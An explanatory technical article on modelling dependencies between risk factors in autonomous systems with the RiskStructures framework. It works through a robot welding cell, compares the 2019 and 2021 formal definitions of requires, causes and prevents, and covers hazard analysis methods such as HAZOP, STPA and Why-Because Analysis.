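# Modelling how risk factors depend on each other in autonomous systems: requires, causes and prevents

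## Risk factors and the example of a shared welding cell

A risk analysis of a robot, a vehicle or another autonomous system usually starts as a list of things that can go wrong. These entries often depend on each other. A robot arm can only hit a person who is within its reach, a worn brake may fail completely if nobody repairs it, and an emergency stop can keep one danger from leading to the next. Engineers model these dependencies by stating them precisely enough to draw, calculate with and check. In most of them, one entry requires, causes or prevents another.

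The practice is older than autonomous machines. In 1962 Bell Laboratories introduced the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes, and Boeing then adopted it for aerospace (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *JFTA-Bench*, 2026). The computer scientist Mario Gleirscher published a first version of the RiskStructures framework in 2017, in a paper on automated vehicles. Gleirscher (2019) developed it in *Risk Structures*, acknowledging the influence of techniques like the fault tree but also aiming for a risk model that a robot could carry on board and use while operating. Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock (2021) gave the framework its full algebraic form in *RiskStructures*. A research tool called Yap reads risk models written in a small language made for the purpose.

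### Hazard, accident and risk

An autonomous system chooses and carries out at least some of its actions without a person commanding each one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists several current cases, including a robot that plans its own grasp on space debris and a drone that searches for a fire, approaches it and tries to put it out. People are involved in most of these cases. A human supervises the fire-fighting drone, and in the automated driving case the humans are the other road users.

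A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, and an accident (also called a "mishap" or "loss") is the harmful event itself. A deer on the road ahead of a car is a hazard, and hitting it is an accident. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) defines a state as hazardous if it has a nonzero likelihood of leading to a loss, whether the source is a malfunction inside the vehicle or a condition outside it. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018) also allows one hazard to be a causal factor of another, so hazards can form chains of dependencies.

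Likelihood is how probable an event is, and severity is how bad its consequences are. Risk combines them. In *RiskStructures*, Gleirscher and colleagues define it as the possibility of undesired outcomes of an action whose outcome is uncertain, and name four quantities for assessing it:

- the likelihood of the hazard
- the likelihood that a person or thing of value is exposed to it
- the likelihood of the undesired outcome once the hazard has occurred
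- the severity of that outcome

Arab and colleagues, however, use "risk of loss" to mean only the likelihood that a hazardous state ends in a loss within a limited time, and *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) applies the same definition to mobile robots. The broader sense, which includes severity, suits a list of unlike harms better, because without severity a light touch and a crushing blow count as equal risks if they are equally likely.

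*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) contains an ordinary risk list, in which each dangerous phenomenon has its own risk index. Four phenomena, including obstacles on the ground and the crushing of the robot by a vehicle or a worker, start at 6, the highest value on the list. With the proposed mitigation measures, the estimated index falls to 1 for all but two of the phenomena. These separate scores are useful, but an engineer cannot tell from them whether an obstacle on the ground also makes the crushing more likely.

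### The welding cell

*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a manufacturing cell at a UK company. The University of Sheffield has a replica of the cell. A stationary robot arm and a spot welder stand in a safeguarded area. A workbench next to this area has two handover places, where the robot and a human operator exchange parts.

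*YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes a repeating work cycle. The operator puts a workpiece on the bench. The robot takes it to the welding machine, and the two machines weld it jointly. The robot then returns the finished piece to the bench, where the operator removes it and supplies the next workpiece.

Two sensors monitor the cell. A rotating laser range finder measures how far an intruding person or object is from the welder, and triggers a slow-down or an emergency stop if the intruder approaches. A light barrier, a curtain of light at the workbench, triggers a stop if something such as an arm reaches across it while the robot or the welder is active. The safety controller, which is software, uses the sensor readings to detect dangerous situations and respond to them.

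*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) analyses part of the cell's risk and identifies seven factors. The letters in each factor's abbreviation come from the key words of its description, such as H for human, R for robot and W for workbench (or welding, in WS).

| Code | What happens | Intended response or safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| HW | The operator reaches into the workbench while the robot is away from it | If the robot brings a workpiece to the bench, limit its power and force |
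| HRW | The operator and the robot use the workbench at the same time | Stop the robot until the operator has left the bench |
| HS | The operator has entered the safeguarded area while the robot is moving or the welder is active | Switch off the welder and adapt the robot's speed to the operator's distance |
| HC | The operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is active | Switch off the welder and stop the robot; restart only through a reset procedure |
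| RT | The robot arm touches the operator | Avoid active contact |
| RC | The robot arm collides harshly with the operator | Avoid harsh collisions |
| WS | Welding sparks injure the operator, for instance by burning the skin | Reduce injuries from sparks |

Gleirscher and Calinescu call the first four latent causes, meaning that when one arises, there is still time to prevent the accident. The last three are accidents. The division is not entirely firm, because the paper lists RT with the accidents in its safety analysis but later calls it an incident.

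Each of the four latent causes combines a condition of the person with a condition of the machines. A situation counts as HC, for example, only if the welder is active and an operator is near it. Two factors that share a condition, such as the operator's position, will therefore rarely be independent.

### The phases of a risk factor

RiskStructures models each hazard as a risk factor, a small state machine that is always in one of a few states, called phases, and changes phase only on certain events. The basic version has three phases. A factor is inactive when the danger is absent, active when it is present, and mitigated when an action has brought the situation under control but not yet returned it to normal.

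HC shows the full circuit, in the version that Gleirscher and Calinescu modelled:

1. HC begins inactive. The operator approaches the welding spot during welding, and this event, an endangerment, makes HC active.
2. The range finder reports someone close. The controller stops the robot and the welder, puts the cell into its stopped mode and notifies the operator to leave.
3. Once the notice is on and the range finder no longer reports anyone close, HC is mitigated. The operator is out of immediate danger, but no work is getting done.
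4. After the operator has left the safeguarded area, the controller cancels the notice and returns the cell to normal operation. This last event is a resumption, and HC is inactive again.

Two more events can change a factor's phase. A fresh endangerment, such as an erroneous robot movement, can take a factor from mitigated back to active. A direct mitigation removes the danger without passing through the mitigated phase, as when a driver who is too close to the car in front brakes. Any other event leaves the phase unchanged.

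Gleirscher uses the example of failed brakes to explain why the mitigated phase is separate from the inactive one. A car whose brakes have failed can stop somewhere safe, where it is in much less danger than it was on the road, but the factor becomes inactive only when the brakes are repaired. A model with two phases would have to treat the stopped car either as fully sound or as still driving without working brakes. The framework ranks the active phase as worse than the other two, but it doesn't rank inactive against mitigated unless the engineer chooses to.

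Risk factors with no mitigation are called final. A factor can stop being final when engineers add a new safety measure, as certain injuries in certain collisions did once cars had airbags.

The 2018 and 2020 versions of the framework added a fourth phase, mishap, for the accident that follows from a factor. A mishap event starts this phase, and an alleviation limits the harm afterwards. In Gleirscher's account of Yap, a complete shutdown of the cell and an emergency call are examples of alleviation. The 2021 algebra goes back to three phases. Gleirscher and colleagues merge the mishap into the active phase and represent the accident as a separate final factor, which keeps the proofs simpler. Anyone comparing two published models of the same cell therefore needs to know which version each follows.

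Arab and colleagues also used a state machine, which they added to two established methods of hazard analysis because neither described how a vehicle moves from a hazard to a loss. Its events are similar to those listed above and include the detection of a hazard, an escalation of risk, a mitigating action and the loss itself.

### Conditional probability and independence

The move from active to mishap is uncertain, so a model may assign it a probability. Gleirscher and Calinescu assume a 20% chance of an accident if HC goes undetected or the controller reacts too late. This is a conditional probability, written Pr[X | Y] and read "the probability of X given Y". It is the share of cases with Y in which X also happens, or Pr[X and Y] divided by Pr[Y].

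In Gleirscher's Yap example, the operator decides to enter the cell 90% of the time when entry is permitted and 20% of the time when it is not. Assuming, for illustration, that entry is permitted half of the time, the overall probability of a decision to enter is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Only then can one multiply their overall probabilities to find how often both occur. Permission and entry are not independent, so the probability of "permitted and decides to enter" is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, not 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. The inputs are also uncertain, since Gleirscher and Calinescu had no industrial data for their own model of the cell and relied on best guesses.

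### Risk states and the risk space

A risk state is the phase of every factor at one moment, such as HW active, HC inactive, WS inactive, and so on for the remaining factors. The risk space is the set of all risk states. Each factor has three phases, so n factors have 3ⁿ risk states, and the seven factors of the welding cell have 3⁷ = 2,187.

Most of these combinations cannot occur. A single operator cannot have an arm on the workbench and stand at the welding spot at the same time, so HRW and HC will not be active together, and Gleirscher's Yap model includes a rule that excludes this pairing. The other five factors can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways, so the rule removes 243 risk states. Other combinations cannot occur because nothing would cause them, such as a harsh collision while the operator is nowhere near the robot.

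Gleirscher and Calinescu built their model of the cell one factor at a time and recorded how the risk space grew. The constraints in the table are the dependencies they added at each step.

| Factor added | Constraints so far | Risk states in the model | 3ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| HS | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| WS | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| HRW | 7 | 16 | 81 |
| HW | 8 | 36 | 243 |
| RT | 9 | 50 | 729 |
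| RC | 15 | 122 | 2,187 |

The reduction to under 6% in the last row is slightly overstated, because the model contains no mitigations for RT and RC. Those two factors arguably have only two usable phases each, which would make the fair maximum 3⁵ × 2² = 972. The HW row avoids this problem because all five factors up to that point have mitigations, and 36 of its 243 states remain, about 15%. The reduction is large in either case. In the full seven-factor model, the 122 risk states also represent 12,079 more detailed process states in which the controller has sensed at least one danger.

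Other risk states can occur but hardly matter. An airbag that would fail to open, for example, matters only in a crash. Gleirscher expects only a small subset of a risk space to be relevant to a machine in operation, but expects this subset to be difficult to find because relevance can depend on circumstances known only at run time.

Each rule that shrinks the space depends on an assumption about the cell. The rule that HRW and HC cannot be active together assumes a single operator. If a colleague walks in to help, one person can share the bench with the robot while the other stands near a welder that is still running. HRW and HC are then both active, but the rule excludes that combination from the model.

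## What requires, causes and prevents mean exactly

Each dependency removes risk states or steps from a model, so two engineers who read the same dependency differently end up with different models of the same cell. In everyday English, "a collision requires a near-collision" could mean that the near-collision must come first or that both may begin at once. Similarly, "water causes a gripper to be slippery" leaves it unclear whether the gripper must stay slippery for as long as it is wet. RiskStructures has formulas for such cases, but the 2019 and 2021 versions differ, and some formulas don't match the explanations beside them.

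### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an event if the event cannot happen without it. It is sufficient if the event always happens once the condition holds. "A requires B" means that B is necessary for A, and "A causes B" means that A is sufficient for B. "A prevents B" means that A is sufficient for B's absence.

People confuse "requires" and "causes" because in both, one danger leads to another. In his 2019 slides, Gleirscher uses the minimal example "collision requires near-collision". The reverse link, "near-collision causes collision", would be false, because most near-collisions end without a crash. By contrast, an airbag that fires by mistake may be enough to make a driver lose control, but drivers also lose control for other reasons, so the misfiring is sufficient but not necessary.

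These relations are weaker than causal claims in the philosophical sense. The same slides cite David Lewis's 1973 account, on which "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds, and raise the question of which worlds are closest. A RiskStructures dependency avoids that question because it only limits which phases may follow which. "A causes B" therefore also holds when A and B always start together because of a third factor, and it holds trivially if A never becomes active.

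### Two ways to write a dependency

One way to define a dependency is as the set of steps it allows. A step is a pair of risk states (s, s′), the state before and the state after. Two factors with three phases each have 9 risk states together, and so 9 × 9 = 81 possible steps. When a model has several dependencies, a step must belong to all of their sets, so the order in which an engineer adds them makes no difference.

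The other way is temporal logic, which describes a whole run of states. In the formulas below, A means that A is active, and ¬A means that A is inactive or mitigated.

- □ φ: φ holds in every state of the run.
- ○ φ: φ holds in the next state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): φ holds until ψ does, and ψ must eventually hold.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): the same, except that ψ may never hold, in which case φ holds forever.

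### Requires

Gleirscher (2019) defines "A requires B" as the set of pairs (s, s′) in which, if A is active in s′, then B is active in s. The easiest way to count these pairs is to subtract the ones that break the rule. In a forbidden pair, A is active afterwards (1 phase) and B is inactive or mitigated beforehand (2 phases), while A's earlier phase and B's later phase can each be any of the 3. That makes 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 forbidden pairs, so 63 of the 81 pairs are allowed.

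The temporal formula in the same paper, ignoring a time limit on the W, is □(¬A W B). It means that, at every moment, A must not be active until B is. Because this must hold at every moment, the formula is equivalent to □(A → B), "whenever A is active, B is active too". Seven of the nine risk states satisfy this, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of states.

Neither definition implies the other. If A and B are both inactive and become active in the same step, this satisfies the temporal formula, because B is active whenever A is, but not the relation, because B was not active in the previous state. If B is already active and ends in the step in which A begins, this satisfies the relation but not the temporal formula. Only 45 pairs satisfy both definitions.

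This matters in the welding cell. In the Yap model, Gleirscher specifies that HRW (operator and robot both at the workbench) requires HW. Gleirscher and Calinescu describe HW as the operator reaching into the workbench while the robot is away. On that description, HW ends when the robot arrives and HRW begins. The relation allows this handover but forbids HRW from staying active in the next step, because HW was no longer active in the state before. The Yap paper describes HW more simply, as a human arm on the workbench. With that description, HW stays active alongside HRW, so the relation allows HRW to continue.

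The relation also extends back only one step, so it is not enough for B to have been active ten steps earlier. For damage that outlasts its cause, an engineer needs a different formula, □(A → B has been active before). The 2019 paper defines an operator for "has held before" but does not use it in "requires".

In the 2021 version, Gleirscher and colleagues keep the relation unchanged but drop the temporal formula. They also reclassify "requires" from weak causality, where the two events are simultaneous, to strong causality, where one follows the other, and this new label fits the relation.

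### Causes

In the 2019 relation, "A causes B" means that if A is active in s or in s′, then B is active in s′. Of the nine combinations of A's earlier and later phases, five include at least one active phase. A forbidden pair combines one of these five with any of B's three earlier phases and either of the two later phases of B other than active, so 30 of the 81 pairs are forbidden and 51 are allowed.

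Gleirscher remarks that this relation allows B to follow immediately or with a delay of one step, but the relation as printed does not allow the delay. If A becomes active in a step while B stays inactive, then A is active in s′ and B is not. The relation requires B to be active in s′ whenever A is, so it forbids this step.

The temporal formula for "causes", □(A → ○(B U ¬A)), allows B to start one state after A. If A is active now, B is active from the next state until A stops. However, U (until) makes the formula false if A never stops. An accident with no mitigation stays active forever, so it could not cause anything under this formula. Replacing U with W (weak until) would fix this.

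In 2021, Gleirscher and colleagues narrowed the relation so that it applies only in the step in which A becomes active, and only if B is not already mitigated. In that case, B must be active in s′. This forbids 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairs and leaves 73. In the accompanying text, they still write that B must become active in the same state as A or the next one, but the formula again permits only the same state, unless B is already mitigated.

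The table tests each definition on four steps.

| Definition | Pairs left of 81 | A and B become active together | A becomes active, B stays inactive | A becomes active as B becomes inactive | A stays active while B goes from active to mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A requires B, temporal (2019) | 49 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| A requires B, relation (2019 and 2021) | 63 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
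| A causes B, temporal (2019) | 75 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| A causes B, relation (2019) | 51 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| A causes B, relation (2021) | 73 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

The last column shows the main practical gain of the 2021 version. Both papers use the example of a robot whose gripper is slippery because its fingers are wet, and which responds by gripping harder. Under the 2019 relation, the slipperiness must stay active as long as the fingers are wet, so no mitigation can succeed until they dry. Under the 2021 relation, the wet fingers make the gripper slippery at the start, but the robot can mitigate the slipperiness while they are still wet.

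### Both relations on one pair

With the relations as printed, "A causes B" and "B requires A" conflict when used together. Gleirscher and colleagues use both for the wet and slippery gripper and for the misfiring airbag and loss of control, which seems a natural way to express that A is both necessary and sufficient for B. But when the fingers become wet, "causes" means the gripper must be slippery in the same step, while "requires" rules this out because the fingers were not wet in the previous state. A model that starts with everything inactive could therefore never contain a wet gripper.

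The risk graph that Yap generates for the airbag example contains a step in which both factors become active together. This step agrees with the temporal reading of "requires" but not with the relation in the same paper. An engineer who wants to apply both rules to one pair of factors should use the same-state reading, □(B → A), for the necessary condition.

### Three meanings of prevents

Both papers define "prevents" in words, without a formula, and the 2021 wording is "prevents or impedes". Impeding is weaker than preventing, because an impeded event is less likely but can still happen. A set of allowed steps cannot express this difference in likelihood, which needs a probability. Actual prevention has at least three distinct cases.

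**One factor blocks another.** In the Yap model, HRW prevents HC (the operator is close to the welding spot). The narrowest formula is □((A ∧ ¬B) → ○¬B), which means that B cannot become active while A is active. It forbids only 6 of the 81 pairs. It works in one direction, so B may already be active when A starts, and both may start in the same step. If two factors can never be active together for physical reasons, the right formula is □¬(A ∧ B), which leaves 8 risk states and 64 pairs. Excluding the combination of HRW and HC from the welding cell's risk space assumes this stronger, two-way reading.

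**A factor blocks a mitigation.** A driver who has lost control of the car cannot swerve out of a near-collision, so the danger stays active. The framework calls this relation preventsMit. Taken literally, it only stops a factor from going from active to mitigated, which is 3 forbidden pairs. But in the 2021 road example, swerving and braking is a direct mitigation, which the literal reading does not cover. To block that as well, the rule must forbid every way out of the active phase. In the same example, loss of control also blocks its own mitigation, so once active it stays active.

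**A mitigation blocks a factor.** People usually mean this when they call a safety measure preventive, but the framework has no separate relation for it. It doesn't always need one. If a collision requires a near-collision, then swerving out of the near-collision also removes a necessary condition of the collision. Under the relational form of "requires", the collision can still begin in the same step as the mitigation, because the near-collision was active in the state before, whereas the temporal form rules this out. The relational form is more cautious here, since a real swerve can come too late.

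### All of, at least one of, n of

Many factors have several possible preconditions. "A requires B and C" normally means that both must be active. The variant requires₁ means that at least one must be active, and Yap's requiresNOf lets the modeller set the number. Fault trees represent these conditions with different gates.

Gleirscher specifies that the robot arm touching the operator (RT) requires at least one of HRW, HS and HC. These three factors have 27 combinations of phases. RT can become active from 19 of them under "at least one of", from 7 under "at least two of", and from only 1 under "all of". HRW and HC cannot be active together, so choosing "all of" by mistake would produce a model in which the robot can never touch the operator.

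Lists on the left-hand side are less clear. According to the 2021 table, "F and G cause H" means that either one is enough. In both papers, though, the formula puts "there is a factor in the list such that" before the whole if-then statement. A single factor that does not meet the "if" part therefore satisfies the rule, so H has to follow only when F and G both meet the "if" part. Both readings are useful in different situations. It is safer to write two separate rules for "either one" and to define a combined factor for "both together".

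### The nine constraints and six dimensions

Gleirscher lists nine constraints in 2019 and says that many more are possible. In the table, F and G stand for lists of factors.

| Constraint | Meaning in 2019 | What changes in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| causes | Activation of F activates all of G | Applies only when F becomes active, and spares a mitigated factor |
| causes⁻¹ | Mitigation of F activates G | Nothing; Yap still lacks it |
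| requires | Activation of F needs earlier activation of all of G | Weak becomes strong |
| requires₁ | Activation of F needs earlier activation of at least one of G | Weak becomes strong; Yap now has it |
| prevents | Activation of F blocks activation of G | Weak becomes strong; "or impedes" added |
| preventsMit | Activation of F blocks mitigation of G | Weak becomes strong; "or impedes" added |
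| excludes | Activation of F makes G inactive | Weak becomes strong |
| direct | A factor can go straight from active to inactive | "Can" becomes "must": it has no other way to become inactive |
| offRepair | A factor cannot go straight from active to inactive | Nothing |

The last two rows concern a single factor. Failed brakes are a typical case for offRepair.

"Excludes" is easy to mistake for "prevents". If A prevents B, an inactive B stays inactive. If A excludes B, an active B becomes inactive because A has replaced it or made it meaningless. B's danger may still be there, but the model now counts it under A.

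Six dimensions lie behind the table:

- **Phases:** which phase of one factor the rule links to which phase of the other, such as active to active or mitigated to active (six options).
- **Direction:** forward from a cause to its effects, or backward from an effect to its preconditions.
- **Polarity:** whether the rule obliges, permits or inhibits.
- **Causality:** weak for simultaneous events, strong for successive ones.
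- **Multiplicity:** how many factors stand on each side, from one-to-one to many-to-many, plus rules about a single factor (five options).
- **Combination:** at most, exactly or at least *m* out of *n* factors.

Multiplying the number of options in each dimension gives 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 1,080 possible constraints. Gleirscher notes that many of these would be duplicates or have no practical use. The dimensions are more useful as a checklist for a rule written in plain words. For instance, "The stop prevents the collision" leaves open whether the stop has to come first.

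### When a mitigation creates a new hazard

The gripper example also shows how a response to one danger can lead to another:

1. Water or oil gets on the robot's fingers, and the gripper becomes slippery.
2. The robot senses the slip and grips harder, so that it doesn't drop the object.
3. The pressure may rise above what the object can bear.
4. Too much pressure can damage the object, and so can a fall.

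Causes⁻¹ is meant for links from a mitigation to a factor, such as the one from gripping harder to high pressure. Yap does not support that constraint, and Gleirscher and colleagues leave the link out of the factor list in their Yap script for this example. It appears only in the control part of the script, where one action raises the pressure, another checks it against a threshold for the object, and a third lowers it to the threshold. The factor list still shows that high pressure can arise, but someone who reads only that list cannot tell that the robot's own response produces it.

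Writing "gripping harder causes high pressure" would be too strong, because it would mean that every increase in grip is excessive, even a small one on a solid steel part. The rule would also never apply if it depended on the mitigated phase, because the script declares the slip's mitigation as direct.

Gleirscher and colleagues also leave out "high pressure causes damage", because they plan for the robot to limit the pressure in time. Another reason to leave it out is that, under its formula, "causes" makes both factors active in the same step, so the damage would already be done when the limiter reacted. "Causes" is therefore the wrong relation between two factors if a mitigation is supposed to come between them. In the script, damage instead requires at least one of high pressure and a failed grip, so the limiter can act before damage occurs.

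Another rule in the script, mitPreventsMit, covers the conflict between the two responses, in which limiting the pressure blocks the stronger grip that would stop the slip. Neither table of nine constraints includes this relation, although the welding cell also uses it, where mitigating HRW blocks the mitigation of HS and HC. For the gripper, the paper rates the chance of an accident as high from slipping and medium from excessive pressure, but gives pressure the higher severity range, 3 to 8 compared with 2 to 6 for slipping. The dependency specifies that the robot cannot use both responses, but not which one it should choose.

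### Dependencies and severity ranges

RiskStructures can give each factor a severity range, from its least to its worst expected consequences. The range of a whole risk state is the smallest one that covers the ranges of all its active factors. If the ranges of two linked factors are incompatible, comparing risk states becomes less informative.

The two versions of the framework give opposite rules for this:

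| Dependency | 2019 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | A's range contains B's | B's range contains A's |
| A requires B | B's range contains A's | A's range contains B's |

The 2019 rule on "causes" has some merit, because if A always brings about B, everything B can lead to is also a consequence of A. By the 2021 paper's reasoning, A should have at most the potential impacts of B. B is active whenever A activates it, so the state as a whole covers B's consequences anyway.

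Gleirscher and colleagues support their choice with the airbag example, where the misfiring has the range 5 to 12 and the loss of control 2 to 17. With "causes" and these ranges, 7 of the 12 mitigation steps in the risk graph strictly lower the risk, compared with 5 if the ranges are swapped. With "requires", 4 of 7 steps strictly lower it, compared with 3 if the ranges are swapped. No step raises the risk in any of these cases. The comparison uses a single pair of factors and shows how finely the model can rank its states, not how harmful a misfiring airbag is.

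Another example in the same paper also violates the containment rule. A collision requires a near-collision, so the collision's range should contain the near-collision's, but the collision's range is 10 to 20 and the near-collision's is 5 to 18. The upper end is higher for the consequence than for the precondition in all three examples: the airbag (17 against 12), the collision (20 against 18) and the gripper (10 for damage against 8 for high pressure). It is reasonable to keep this condition on the upper ends as a check and to treat the containment rule as optional.

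If two independent objects could each suffer damage between 5 and 10, the range covering both is still 5 to 10, as if only one were at stake. The papers suggest adding a factor for the combined damage, with the summed range of 10 to 20. The two original factors cause it, and it excludes them so that the model doesn't also count their separate ranges. The new factor must become active only when both objects are in danger, so "cause" here has to mean that both original factors are needed to activate it. All ranges must also use one scale, which is hard to justify when one factor injures a person and another damages a workpiece.

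### Choosing a relation

A good first step is to write the dependency as an ordinary sentence and look for a counterexample. A counterexample to "A requires B" is a case of A without B, and one to "A causes B" is a case where A occurred but B did not follow.

| What the engineer knows | Relation to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot touch the operator unless HRW, HS or HC is active | requires, "at least one of" | Is the list of preconditions complete? |
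| A wet gripper is always slippery | causes | Does it happen at once, with no time for a mitigation in between? |
| A wet gripper is often slippery | None of these; a probability | How often, and under what conditions? |
| One operator cannot be at the bench and at the welding spot | Two-way exclusion, □¬(A ∧ B) | Is there ever a second operator? |
| A driver without control cannot swerve | preventsMit | Does the rule also block direct mitigation? |
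| A safety stop keeps a later accident from happening | requires, from the accident to the danger that the stop removes | Can the accident begin in the same step as the stop? |
| Gripping harder always crushes this object | causes⁻¹ | Would a gentler increase be safe? |
| Limiting the grip undoes the response to slipping | mitPreventsMit | Which of the two dangers is worse? |

It also helps to note whether the precondition in "requires" must come earlier, be active at the same time, or merely have occurred at some point, because the keyword alone doesn't define the timing.

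It is usually better to leave out a dependency if the evidence for it is weak. Gleirscher and colleagues prove that adding constraints can remove behaviour from a model but never add any. If a constraint is missing, engineers therefore spend time examining combinations that cannot occur. But a wrong constraint can remove the sequence of events that leads to an injury, so nobody examines it.

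## Finding the dependencies and writing them down

A wrong link does more harm than a missing one, so it makes sense to collect many candidate links but add one to the model only if a search for counterexamples finds none. Candidates come from the machine's tasks, established hazard analysis methods and accident records.

### From the hazard list to a table

Gleirscher divides the work in the welding cell into activities, such as welding and exchanging a workpiece, and lists the hazards in each. For the next step, Gleirscher and colleagues suggest a table with a row for each situation and a column for each risk factor, grouped by the machine's actions. A situation covers the surroundings, the current task or operating mode, and any dangers already present. They offer the table as a guide to what data to collect and don't evaluate it as a method.

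For each entry, the engineers reason backward to why the factor would occur during this action in this situation, and forward to what would happen if it did. Six questions make this reasoning more specific. The answers below are for HRW (the shared workbench) while the robot delivers a workpiece.

| Question | Answer for HRW |
|---|---|
| 1. How likely is the factor? | A best guess, for lack of industrial data |
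| 2. How likely and how severe is an accident that follows from it? | The arm may touch the operator (RT) or, with worse consequences, collide harshly (RC) |
| 3. Which other factors are linked to its activation? | HW comes first, HC cannot arise meanwhile, and RT may follow |
| 4. Which mitigations are available? | Stop the robot and signal the operator to leave the bench |
| 5. What risk of an accident remains after the mitigation? | The operator may still bump into the stationary arm |
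| 6. Which other factors are linked to its mitigation? | It blocks the responses to HS and HC |

Questions 3 and 6 produce the links. The other four produce the likelihoods, severities and mitigations that engineers need for calculating risk later.

Gleirscher and colleagues fill in such a table for a car, with seven situations and five factors. Many of the 35 entries only refer to another entry, which reduces the work. Each situation has its own row because two factors can be linked in one situation but not in another. For example, an airbag that fires by mistake can make a human driver lose control. In autonomous mode it may injure the people in the car, but a crash is unlikely. An engineer who works from a plain list of factors could easily write "misfiring causes loss of control" for both modes.

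### Where candidate links come from

Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) began at Imperial Chemical Industries in 1964. A team takes a design, picks a parameter such as flow or temperature, and applies guide words such as "none", "more" and "reverse" to find deviations from the intended behaviour, as Thomas (2013) explains in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, so one row of the worksheet can hold two candidate links. Variants for software add guide words such as "early" and "late". In the welding cell, applying "early" to the robot's move to the bench gives the case where the robot arrives while the operator is still positioning a part, which connects HW to HRW. Because the team studies one deviation at a time, it can miss problems that arise only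 when several deviations interact.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a component, lists the ways it can fail and follows the effects forward. An airbag can fail to fire or fire unprompted, and these failures lead to different dangers. In the welding cell, an FMEA would identify a light barrier that no longer detects an arm, or a range finder that reports too late. FMEA is good for finding candidate "causes" dependencies, but poor for finding accidents in which every component works as designed.

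System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead. Analysts draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and check four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command that stops the robot when someone is at the bench, these are:

- The controller doesn't give the command, or the robot doesn't follow it.
- The controller gives it where stopping is itself dangerous, for instance if the arm would trap the operator.
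- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon, so the robot restarts while the operator is still there.

The analysts then look for reasons, such as a controller that wrongly treats the bench as clear because a sensor has failed or its signal arrives late. STPA is therefore useful for links that involve mitigations, which an analysis of broken parts tends to miss. Thomas is a proponent of STPA, but some evidence from outside that group also supports it. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective of the three but the slowest. The students had only a short training, so experts might get different results, and the experiment tested how well they identified requirements,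 not links.

Accident records show sequences that certainly can happen, including some that nobody imagined, but their stated causes can be incomplete. In 1993, the brakes of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 engaged late at Warsaw. The aircraft overran the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two people died. The official statement of probable cause covered the crew's decisions, the weather and the design of the braking systems. It left out the bank, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment, although these facts were in the body of the report. *Unfall-Analyse* (German for "accident analysis") describes how two analysts tested pairs of facts from the same report for causal links. They traced all the deaths and damage to one event, the collision with the bank, which depended on both the overrun and the bank being there.

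### Would it have happened anyway?

The analysts of the Warsaw crash used Why-Because Analysis, which is built around a counterfactual test. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* describes the test for two events, A and B, that both happened. The analyst imagines that A had not happened and everything else was unchanged. A is a necessary causal factor of B if B would then not have happened either, but not if B could still have happened.

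The test separates causes from correlations. In an invented example, operators with spark burns (WS) have often also been in contact with the robot arm (RT) during the same visit to the welder. RT is not a causal factor of WS, because the sparks would have burned the operator even if the arm had missed. Neither injury would have happened if the operator had stayed out of the safeguarded area, so being in that area (HS) is a shared cause. The model therefore needs a link between HS and each injury but none between the injuries. The injuries would need a link if the operator had flinched from the sparks into the arm, so the analyst needs to know the details of the case.

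Overlooking a shared cause can make a safeguard seem more reliable than it is. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its engineers originally believed that the primary and backup O-rings in a booster joint were independent, but low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both, and they failed together in 1986.

A passed test supports "requires" but not "causes". The aircraft at Warsaw would not have hit the bank without overrunning the runway, but most overruns end with minor damage. The test also covers only one occasion, so to turn its result into a general rule, the engineer has to ask whether B could ever happen without A.

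There are cases in which the test fails or gives no clear answer:

- **Two sufficient causes.** Both the impact and the fire damaged the aircraft at Warsaw. Without the fire there would still have been damage, so the fire fails the test, although it plainly did damage. The analyst has to recognise such cases and settle the link in another way.
- **A supposition too far from the facts.** A passenger died from carbon monoxide. For the cabin air to have been clean, the fire and perhaps the whole accident would have had to go differently, and nobody can say whether the passenger would have lived. The analysis relies on the pathologist's finding instead.
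- **A failed barrier.** *Causal Analysis* warns that counterfactual reasoning can be difficult when the suspected cause is the failure of a safeguard. If the light barrier in the welding cell fails and the arm hits the operator, a working barrier might have stopped the robot in time or might not. Read strictly, "might not" means that the failure is no causal factor. It is more useful to record the link with a probability.

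A can also be a causal factor of B in this sense, and B of C, without A being a causal factor of C, so a shortcut from A to C needs its own test.

Testing every pair is rarely practical. The worked analysis of the deaths and damage at Warsaw has 20 entries, which would make 380 ordered pairs. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* reports from experience that analysts with some engineering sense need 2 to 10 tests per entry, or 40 to 200 for a list of this length. They can then quickly catch many of the links they missed by looking for entries that have no cause in the model and asking whether one is obvious. In the Warsaw analysis, the passenger's fractures at first had no cause, although the list already included the passenger's collision with the cabin interior.

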